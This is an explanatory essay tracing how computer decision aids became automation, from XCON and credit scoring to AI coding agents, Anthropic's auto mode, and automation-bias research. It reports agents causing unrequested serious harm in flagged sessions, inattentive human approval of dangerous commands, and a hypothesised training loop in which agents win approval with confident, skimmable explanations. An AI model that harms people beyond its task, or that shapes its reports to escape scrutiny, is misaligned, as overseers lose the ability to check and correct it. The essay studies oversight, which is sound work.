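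The program later became much more accurate. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, at an estimated saving of $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that the program configured almost every computer Digital made. A supervisor who had found a fault in every fourth order in 1980 would now have found one in every twentieth to fiftieth order, so each hour of checking would have caught fewer errors.

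Meanwhile much of the skilled work moved from checking orders to maintaining rules, and in 1980 Digital set up a group of 12 people to do it. The program had about 750 rules when it was first delivered and 2,500 by the time Polit wrote. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that by 1987 it had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, which is some 3,100 changes a year, or about 12 every working day. The people maintaining the rules, rather than those handling the orders, now had to understand how Digital's computers fitted together.

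The plants did take back one decision, which was what to do when an order lacked a necessary part. This happened in about a fifth of orders, and the program added the part. The plant managers wanted to assemble what they could and ask the customer about the rest. McDermott was surprised, since adding missing parts had been one of the main reasons for building the program. But he changed the program to configure such orders a second time without the additions.

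XCON succeeded as automation, but it isn't an example of augmentation turning into automation, because Digital wanted to automate the task from the start. Digital also had advantages that MYCIN's builders lacked. It owned both the task and the program, and could tell its plants to use the program. The order was already written down, so nobody had to be interviewed, and a technician would usually notice if a part did not fit.

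### From oracle to reference book

INTERNIST-1 moved in the opposite direction to the one the collapse theory predicts. Jack Myers, an eminent internist, developed it at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s with the computer scientist Harry Pople and, later, the physician Randolph Miller. They designed it to diagnose patients across all of internal medicine. The doctor entered the findings, and the program prompted the doctor for more and then gave a diagnosis.

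*INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 hard cases from a medical journal. The cases had 43 confirmed diagnoses between them. The program found 25, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal found 35. The program did impressively for a computer, but its creators judged it too unreliable to use on patients. It could not reason about anatomy or the order in which symptoms appeared, and it could not explain its diagnoses.

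In the 1980s Miller and his colleagues put the same medical knowledge into a new program for personal computers, Quick Medical Reference (QMR). A doctor could look up the findings that occur in a disease, or the diseases that might produce a finding. QMR could also suggest how two apparently unrelated problems might be connected, or compare two possible diagnoses. It could still rank diagnoses for a case, but this was now one tool among several, and the doctor chose which to use.

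Miller and Masarie (1990) defended the change in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*. In the model they criticized, a doctor who cannot solve a case takes it to the computer, answers its questions and waits for a diagnosis. They thought this wasted what the doctor knew. The doctor has examined the patient and can tell which findings matter and which of the program's suggestions are absurd. The program's strength is that it can list rare diseases a doctor might forget. They wanted the doctor to stay in control and use the program for help with the difficult parts of a case.

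This argument came from experience, not a trial, although trials of doctors working with modern AI have since tested parts of it. Some of the doctor's advantage came from the program's defects, and some from the difficulty of getting everything the doctor had noticed into a computer, and both problems could lessen over time. Miller and Masarie gave a strong reason for making the programs of 1990 into aids, but making a program with better reasoning and fuller records into an aid would need a different reason.

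### When a decision becomes structured

By then, management researchers had proposed a general account of which decisions computers would take over. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) borrowed the economist Herbert Simon's idea that deciding has three phases: noticing the problem, working out the options, and choosing. They called a decision structured if people understood all three phases well enough to write down a procedure for them, semi-structured if they understood only some, and unstructured if they understood none. They proposed the name "decision support systems" for software that helped managers with semi-structured and unstructured decisions.

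They also expected the boundary to move. Reordering stock once required a skilled, well-paid manager. Then researchers found formulas that balanced the cost of ordering against the cost of storage, and for standard items the formulas did better than most managers. Gorry and Scott Morton welcomed this, because once people understood a decision, the system could handle it and free the manager for other work. On this account, decision support is often temporary, lasting only until somebody can write the procedure. Good support may help somebody write it by making people state what information they use and by recording what they decide.

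Lending followed this path. Since the 1950s the American company Fair, Isaac had sold lenders scorecards that gave an applicant points for various facts and added them up. Card companies and car lenders adopted scorecards long before mortgage lenders did. In the early 1990s a mortgage underwriter still read the whole file and weighed a late payment against a steady job, under guidelines that left considerable room for judgement.

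The change came in 1995 from the buyers of mortgages rather than the underwriters. Freddie Mac, one of two government-chartered companies that bought a large share of American home loans, told lenders to use credit scores to decide how closely underwriters should examine an application. A score above 660 called for a basic review, one between 620 and 660 for a fuller one, and one below 620 for particular caution. The underwriter still made the decision. That same year, Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector and its rival Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter, programs that assessed the whole application. Applications the program did not accept went to a person. When it accepted a loan, the lender needed less paperwork and bore less of the responsibility for judging the borrower creditworthy.

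An underwriter who overruled an acceptance now gave up those advantages, so even a lender that trusted its staff had a reason to follow the program. The programs also seem to have been better at assessing loans. *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) compared Loan Prospector with human underwriters on about a thousand loans that Freddie Mac had bought in 1993 and 1994 through an affordable-housing programme. The underwriters would have accepted 52 per cent of them and the software 87 per cent, yet the software predicted defaults more accurately. The three researchers worked for Freddie Mac, which sold the software. They also had data only on loans that lenders had already approved, so they could not tell how well the software would have assessed rejected applicants.

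Credit scoring is a better example than XCON of augmentation turning into automation. The score was at first one more fact for an underwriter to weigh. It then determined how carefully the underwriter reviewed an application, and within a few years it was part of a system that approved ordinary loans by itself. Underwriters still handled difficult applications and verified documents. When a lender simply follows the score, it is unclear who made the decision, a question that later reached the European Union's highest court.

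### Advice that doctors ignore

Hospitals eventually bought something close to the monitor that MYCIN's builders first planned. When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function, and warns of any conflict. After decades of use, these warnings are still advice. Doctors can dismiss most of them and go ahead with the order, and they usually do. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts.

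A high override rate could mean that doctors are judging carefully and the alerts are bad. Nanji and colleagues (2014) looked into this in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, which covered 157,483 alerts. Doctors overrode 53 per cent of them, and reviewers who examined a sample thought about half of the overrides were appropriate. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney function alerts at similar rates, about 77 and 78 per cent, but the reviewers agreed with 92 per cent of the allergy overrides and only 12 per cent of the kidney overrides. Their agreement with the allergy overrides was high enough to suggest that the allergy warnings were mostly useless.

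The doctors appear to have dismissed both kinds of alert at about the same rate, probably because so many of the alerts they saw were not worth reading. If they had been weighing each one, they should have accepted far more of the kidney warnings. The doctors still make all the decisions, but the software has not done much to improve their judgement.

### Automating and informating

The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff spent much of the 1980s in workplaces that were installing computers, among them pulp and paper mills, a telephone company and insurance offices. Zuboff argued in the 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* that the same equipment could both automate work that people used to do and produce a detailed picture of the process, because a machine that controls a process also records it. Zuboff called this second effect "informating". It gives workers something new to understand,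 if their managers let them see the information, train them to interpret it and allow them to act on it.

In the mills, operators who had once judged pulp by its feel and smell moved into control rooms and watched figures on screens. Many found this disorienting at first. One mill also showed the operators of a paper machine, as they worked, what their choices of chemicals and energy cost, and the operators used this to find savings that managers had missed. This is close to what Engelbart wanted, because the operators came to understand the whole process better. It also made some managers uneasy, because the operators were now making judgements that had been part of the managers' job.

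Most of the organisations Zuboff studied mainly automated. At one insurer, the computer took over the rules about which dental treatments a policy covered, and clerks who had needed to know the rules spent more of the day entering data. Managers had a choice, since the same machine could also have been used to teach the clerks more, though a few field sites cannot show how common either choice was. Zuboff thought managers tended to choose automation because informating would have required them to share knowledge on which their authority depended.

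## How did AI copilots become agents?

Engelbart had recommended starting with tools for computer programmers, and companies selling AI assistants in the 2020s also started with programmers. A programmer's work is already text on a computer, and running a program often shows quickly whether it works. In June 2021, GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, announced a preview of GitHub Copilot (GitHub, 2021). Copilot read the code and comments around the programmer's cursor and suggested the next line or an entire function.

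### A line, an answer, a task

GitHub's web page for the Copilot preview, *Your AI pair programmer*, used the slogan "You're the pilot". Programmers could look through several suggestions, accept or reject each one, and edit what they accepted. They had to test the code themselves, because Copilot did not run it. In GitHub's test on a set of Python functions, Copilot got 43 per cent right on the first attempt and 57 per cent within ten. A programmer who accepted everything would soon have had a broken program, so programmers had good reason to read the suggestions. They also still decided what the program should do, how to divide it into functions and which function to write next.

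Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, took larger requests. A programmer could describe a fault in plain words and get back fifty lines of code with an explanation. In its basic form the assistant could not reach the project itself, so the programmer copied the code into place, ran it and pasted any error message back into the chat. Programmers therefore handled every piece of code the assistant wrote before it entered the program, and saw for themselves whether it worked. But the copying and pasting took no judgement, so it was an obvious thing to automate next.

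Coding agents automated the cycle of changing code, running the tests, reading the errors and trying again. Anthropic's Claude Code can do all of this in a project's files, and so can OpenAI's Codex, which has the same name as the model behind the first Copilot. The programmer states a goal and gets back a finished change or a question. At first, Claude Code's users had to approve commands and file changes, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

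On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the first Copilot and an agent that asks before every command are both at level 5, because each acts only when a person approves. But Copilot's users had chosen the step they were working on, while an agent's users approve steps the agent chose, an important difference that the scale doesn't capture.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) roughly measures who decides what in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the decisions in each session and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt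 set off around ten actions.

These percentages count every decision equally, so choosing a programming language, which a company may live with for years, counts as much as choosing a file to edit. Users may also have made some of the planning decisions by choosing from options the agent offered. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of its stops. A user who picks one of several plans has made a planning decision, but the agent came up with the plans.

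The classifier also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, and users with higher ratings delegated more work per prompt. A prompt from a novice set off about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve. Novices' sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or above. Part of this may be circular, because the classifier treated precise instructions as a sign of expertise, and precise instructions are also easier to carry out. Still, the pattern fits Licklider's division of labour fairly well, with people supplying the goals and criteria and the computer doing much of the rest.

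### What Anthropic counts as augmentation

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports, also tracks how people use Claude more generally. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sorts conversations into five types in two groups. The automated group contains "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and "feedback loops", in which the user automates a task and gives feedback as needed. The augmented group contains "learning" (asking for information or explanations), "task iteration" (working on something together) and "validation" (asking for comments on one's own work).

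The split on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, has changed direction once:

| Sample | Augmented | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% |

The remaining few per cent fit neither group. Most of the rise in automated use came from directive conversations, which went from 27 per cent to 39 per cent by August 2025 and fell back to 32 per cent in November. Anthropic (2026) suggested that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, might have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. But it thought the underlying trend was still towards automation, because the automated share was higher in November than in January.

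The August reversal is weaker evidence than it appears because Anthropic had changed the model that sorted the conversations. When Appel and colleagues sorted the August conversations with the older model, the automated share was 45 per cent instead of 49. If about 4 per cent still fitted neither group, augmented use was ahead. Directive use rose under both models, so people probably were delegating more, but whether automation ever overtook augmentation on Claude.ai depends on which model is used to sort the conversations.

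The February figures come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), which is notes on the report Anthropic published in March. Anthropic (2026) attributed the slight rise in augmentation to more learning and validation. Simple questions, such as those about sports results and the weather, also became more common at about the same time. Asking for information counts as learning, so these questions may account for some of the rise in augmentation.

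A larger problem is that coding was moving from the chat service to Claude Code. The share of collaborative work in chat can stay steady even as people automate a good deal of their work elsewhere. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to a chat service and work collaboratively on 53. They then move 20 tasks, with the same mix, to an agent that does them with little discussion. The collaborative share in chat is still 53 per cent, but people now work collaboratively on only about 42 of the 100 tasks.

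Businesses that build Claude into their own software through an interface called the API have used it in a much more automated way. Appel and colleagues put the automated share at 77 per cent in August 2025, and it was still about three-quarters in November. This is unsurprising, since often no person is there to reply to Claude. Anthropic then reported a sharp decrease in February 2026, which is hard to interpret. Each record in the API sample is a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, and Claude Code breaks its work into many small requests. A change in the share may therefore reflect how agents divide up their work as much as how people use them. In the same period, the share of API traffic for automated sales outreach and for automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled.

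The March report also contains a finding against the idea that people delegate more as they get used to AI. On Claude.ai, 29.4 per cent of conversations were directive among people who had signed up at least six months earlier, compared with 38.1 per cent among newer users. The longer-standing users iterated more and succeeded somewhat more often, even on similar tasks. Anthropic took this as evidence against its earlier suggestion that sophisticated users might automate more. But the early users may have differed from later ones from the start, and those who had given up on Claude were no longer in the sample.

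### One model in two products

A later Anthropic report, from June 2026, compares Claude Code with a combined sample from chat and Cowork, its agent for people who are not programmers. Anthropic rated how much each session left for Claude to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and by 0.37 points on average. The difference is clearest for blog posts and articles. The median conversation that produced one in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

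Differences in what people use the two products for explain only about a third of the gap. The rest comes from people delegating more in Claude Code when they do similar tasks. Claude Code sessions also ran more often on Opus, then Anthropic's more capable class of model (54 per cent, against 10 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations). But Anthropic still found a gap of 0.26 points when it compared only sessions that ran on Sonnet, its mid-range class, and concluded that the product probably matters more than the model.

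One likely mechanism is a change in how often the product stops for the user's input. A chat assistant waits for a reply after each answer, so the user can object, add something or change direction, while an agent continues until it has a result to deliver. The company that designs the product decides how often it stops, and can change this without training a new model.

The product may not cause the whole difference, because people choose which product to open. Someone who wants a finished article without discussion may choose Claude Code. But counting Cowork as chat probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, since Cowork is itself an agent. The number of prompts is also a crude measure of how much a person thought. One prompt may contain a careful outline and three pages of notes, while 13 prompts may include several requests to shorten the article.

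### From approving to watching

Manual approval was still the default in Claude Code, but users could choose to let every action through automatically. Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 per cent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. In the chat service, by contrast, long-standing users delegated less than newcomers did.

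More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two findings as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. In older terms, this is a move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

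This is plausible, but the interruptions are not very strong evidence that people were watching closely. New users could stop a bad command by refusing to approve it, so they seldom needed to interrupt. Users who let commands run without approval had interrupting as their main way to intervene, and they still let about nine turns in ten finish. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Not all the interruptions were corrections, either. About 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrected something, while 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

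In the same study, agents "that run for hours" were the exception. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew. The length exceeded by one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then declined somewhat. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed as well as better models.

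People were also less involved in more complex work. They had some involvement in 87 per cent of the actions agents took through the API on the simplest tasks, and in 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people tend to check the fewest steps on the tasks that leave the agent the most to decide.

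### The change of default

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual users and small teams to approve Claude Code's actions by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval. People who had already set a different default could keep it, and large companies had to opt in for the time being. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps.

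The company's main argument was that manual approval had stopped working. Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so users' responses to plans are more telling. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval. The figures for commands and plans measure different things, because a user may reject a safe plan that isn't what they want, or reject a plan only to ask for changes. But they suggest that the same kind of user who clicks through commands will stop and think about a plan, which comes up less often and concerns something the user has a view on.

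Anthropic tested people's judgement of commands directly, using cases with a known answer. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a specially built environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

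| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the check's would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers helped least with the 116 commands that the check missed, catching only 6 of them, about 5 per cent.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, a decline known as approval fatigue. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Outside the experiment, users refused about 3 per cent of all commands. If the testers refused safe commands at a similar rate, they were about 14 percentage points more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one early on, but only about 2 points more likely after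 50 or more prompts. A late approval would then have given Anthropic almost no evidence about whether the command was safe.

### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and wants people to be able to leave it running for hours. It also built the check that performed best. The testers were working on code that was not their own and had nothing to lose. Developers would probably look harder at a command to delete their own database, so owners of real projects may catch well over 13.6 per cent. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual.

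This objection applies less to the decline within sessions, because the testers at the start and the end were in the same artificial situation. But people who click quickly see more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the beginning.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested turned up in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These users' own projects were at risk, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. An AI model graded the harm, and the sample included only users who had let Anthropic use their data.

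The evidence on output has the same weakness. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans shipped about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). But busy teams may have been the first to switch, and more changes do not necessarily mean better software.

The experiment is good evidence that an inattentive approver adds little, but it doesn't show the same about a careful one. When auto mode was still opt-in, Anthropic wrote that it was "arguably a regression" for anyone who actually reviewed every action. With auto mode as the default, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

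Claude Code is a fairly clear case of authority passing from people to a machine. Before August 2026, an agent on the default settings stopped if its user did nothing, but since then it has normally carried on. Many users, though, were already approving actions with little real review before the company changed the default, and others had turned approvals off. The change mattered most to users who were still approving actions, whether or not they read them first.

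### Other companies' agents

OpenAI made a similar but optional change four months earlier. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of Codex in which a separate agent, instead of the user, approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's restricted workspace. OpenAI uses this mode in its own work, on the principle that everyday low-risk actions should go ahead freely and riskier ones should stop for review.

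OpenAI and researchers at Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania studied how much people delegate. In May 2026, according to OpenAI, more than 70 per cent of users gave Codex a task that would take a person over an hour. Buteau's summary of the study puts the share in December 2025 at 35.4 per cent. For tasks of more than eight hours, the share rose from 2.1 to 25.6 per cent. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, not how long the agent ran.

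Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the study compared people's use of Codex and ChatGPT by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. Codex accounted for 99.8 per cent of the output for OpenAI's own employees, 63 per cent for other organisations and 16.5 per cent for individuals. The employees had easy access, training and little reason to worry about cost, so OpenAI presents them as a sign of what others may do under the same conditions. However, they also work for the company that makes Codex. Virtualization Review (2026) points out that the study describes this workforce as atypical, and that a token count does not measure finished or useful work. A token count also does not show whether anybody checked the work.

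Vaughan (2026) cites a study of agents' pull requests on GitHub. In 78.9 per cent of them, a single developer both reviewed the agent's work and committed it to the project. The share with only one human involved rises to 88.7 per cent when it includes pull requests that one person reviewed and nobody modified. Few were reviewed by several people, although many software teams expect this for code that humans write.

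One developer's attention therefore limits how much anyone checks, and the amount to check is growing. Vaughan also mentions an internal Microsoft study in which people who adopted Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent merged roughly 24 per cent more pull requests than those who did not. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company that uses auto mode, agents work on research overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. Engineers still review the code, but only after the agent has chosen how to write it.

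## What happens to people who supervise automation?

Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and they did so more often as the prompts accumulated. Psychologists had spent decades studying similar failures in people who watch over factories and aircraft. They found that these supervisors become less attentive over time and lose the practice and knowledge they need when the machine fails.

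### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers who think operators are slow and unreliable try to automate their work. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the engineers cannot work out how to automate. Mostly they watch the automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong.

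Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes the process swing above and below the target. An operator who has only watched for some years may control the plant like a novice and be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. Operators also take over only when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than when they ran the plant by hand every day.

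Supervisors also need to know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge noted that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an operator answering an alarm has to decide without that preparation. General knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would never acquire the same skills. If so, supervision works best in the first years of automation, and a company that judges it by those years will expect too much of it later.

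Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. According to research on vigilance, even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Plants therefore need alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Operators are traditionally made to keep a log so that they pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

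If a company installs a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, even a rested and attentive expert supervisor cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can only assess whether its decisions look acceptable, using the same human judgement that the company considered inadequate.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or practise on simulators. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought it should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient technically. For dangerous failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and if engineers could not provide one, she thought they should not build the plant. Her last irony was that the most successful automatic systems may need the most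 spending on training, because their operators so rarely get to practise. She reasoned from other people's studies and did not estimate how quickly operators' abilities decline.

### Errors of omission and commission

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) compared people with and without an automated aid in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka's final report to NASA, which supported the work, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students flew a simplified simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right but the aid sometimes was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong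 instruction on another six.

| Events | Average correct, with the aid | Average correct, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6 (no instruction to follow) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka and colleagues defined an error of omission as missing an event that the aid had not announced, and an error of commission as following a wrong instruction from the aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), citing the published paper, reports that students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, against 3 per cent for students without it, and followed about 65 per cent of the wrong instructions.

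The students with the aid still did better overall. They gave about 11.2 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6.2 fewer on events where the aid failed. They would have been better off without it only if a mistake on the second kind of event did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one (11.2 ÷ 6.2). In a real cockpit it might well do that much harm, and an average score would not show this.

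The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. But those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This suggests they relied on it to save effort, although they answered the questions after the flights and may partly have been explaining their own mistakes.

Professionals make the same errors as students in a laboratory, who have little to lose. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. They could have checked for five other signs of fire, and they said afterwards that the message alone would not be enough. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82 per cent correctly when the AI's suggestion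 was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80 to 20 per cent, so experience helped a good deal but did not solve the problem.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The results of Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, were mostly consistent with this. Adding a second person made no measurable difference, though that person also had multiplication problems to do, as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties. Ordering students to verify the aid's instructions made no measurable difference either, nor did putting the word "Verify" on the screen. But teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the average number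 of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. It had no effect on how many events they missed when the aid didn't report them. Training can therefore help somewhat with bad advice, at least for an hour or so.

### Taking over after a failure

People also lose track of a situation when a machine handles it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, then made the system fail. People who had left more of the decisions to the system took longer to decide by themselves afterwards. They also understood the situation less well, probably because they had received information passively instead of working with it. People who had kept some control over the decisions lost less of this understanding.

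Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, studied 30 people running a simulation. Automation helped most when it carried out the actions, as long as everything worked. But people who no longer carried out the actions themselves recovered worse when the automation failed. A company that chooses an arrangement by its results on ordinary days could therefore choose the one that leaves people least able to recover from a failure.

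These experiments measured a loss of awareness, which a person might regain in a few minutes if the situation allows it. They were too short for anyone to lose a skill, and researchers have found skill loss harder to measure.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most discussed recent evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025). At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in examinations without the software during the three months before and the three months after it was introduced.

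| Period | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without its help | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with its help | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

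However, the study had no comparison group of centres without the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors may be more tired and find less. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, among other things, but the patients may also have differed in other ways.

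The figure for examinations with AI is another reason for caution. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of software helps doctors find more adenomas, but these doctors found fewer with it than they had without it a few months earlier. They may have become less careful in every examination, but a change in the patients or the workload would explain the drop just as well.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. Doctors who had become used to the software's markings may instead have looked less carefully when none appeared. That would still harm patients, but the doctors might recover quickly once they noticed it. A trial that randomly gave the software to some centres and not others would test the main finding much better.

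### Google's sleeping commuters

Around 2012, Google's self-driving car project was developing a system that would drive on motorways while a person supervised. It lent cars to employees for their commutes and filmed them. The employees had promised to pay attention at all times, but one turned round to look for a phone charger in the back while the car was travelling at about 65 miles an hour. John Krafcik, who later ran the project under its new name, Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that others had put on make-up or fallen asleep.

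At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds, so a driver who needs five seconds to look up and understand the road may react too late. Google abandoned the assistance product and concentrated on driverless cars. In 2014 it showed a prototype without a steering wheel or pedals.

The reasoning is easy to put in figures. If a supervisor catches a share d of a machine's errors, removing the supervisor multiplies the uncaught errors by

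1 / (1 − d).

Removing a supervisor who catches 90 per cent of the errors lets ten times as many through, while removing one who catches 10 per cent lets through only about 11 per cent more and saves the cost of the supervisor. Inattention therefore weakens the case for keeping a person, even when the machine has not improved. Anthropic's decision to stop asking for approval by default is based on a similar argument.

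But the ratio can't be used to judge whether the machine is safe enough alone. Poor supervision is a reason to change the arrangement, and an engineer can do that either by removing the person or by giving them more to do. In 2017, for example, General Motors released a driving system for motorways that uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. Google's tests are also weaker evidence than their fame suggests, because the company published anecdotes and not error rates, so nobody outside it can tell how many of the commuters drove attentively.

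### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi on agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to supervise it while trying to get something done. To judge a single request for approval properly, the user needs to know what the agent has done, what it plans to do next and what might go wrong. That information is spread over plans, commands and long passages of reasoning, which appear faster than anyone can read. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep their skills up.

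Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that did not arise in Bainbridge's plants, because AI companies can train their systems on people's reactions. Suppose a tired user approves a plan because the explanation reads well. If the developer counts this approval as a success, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed explanations. The next user then has even less reason to look closely. This could happen without anyone intending it. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and does not show it happening in a real product.

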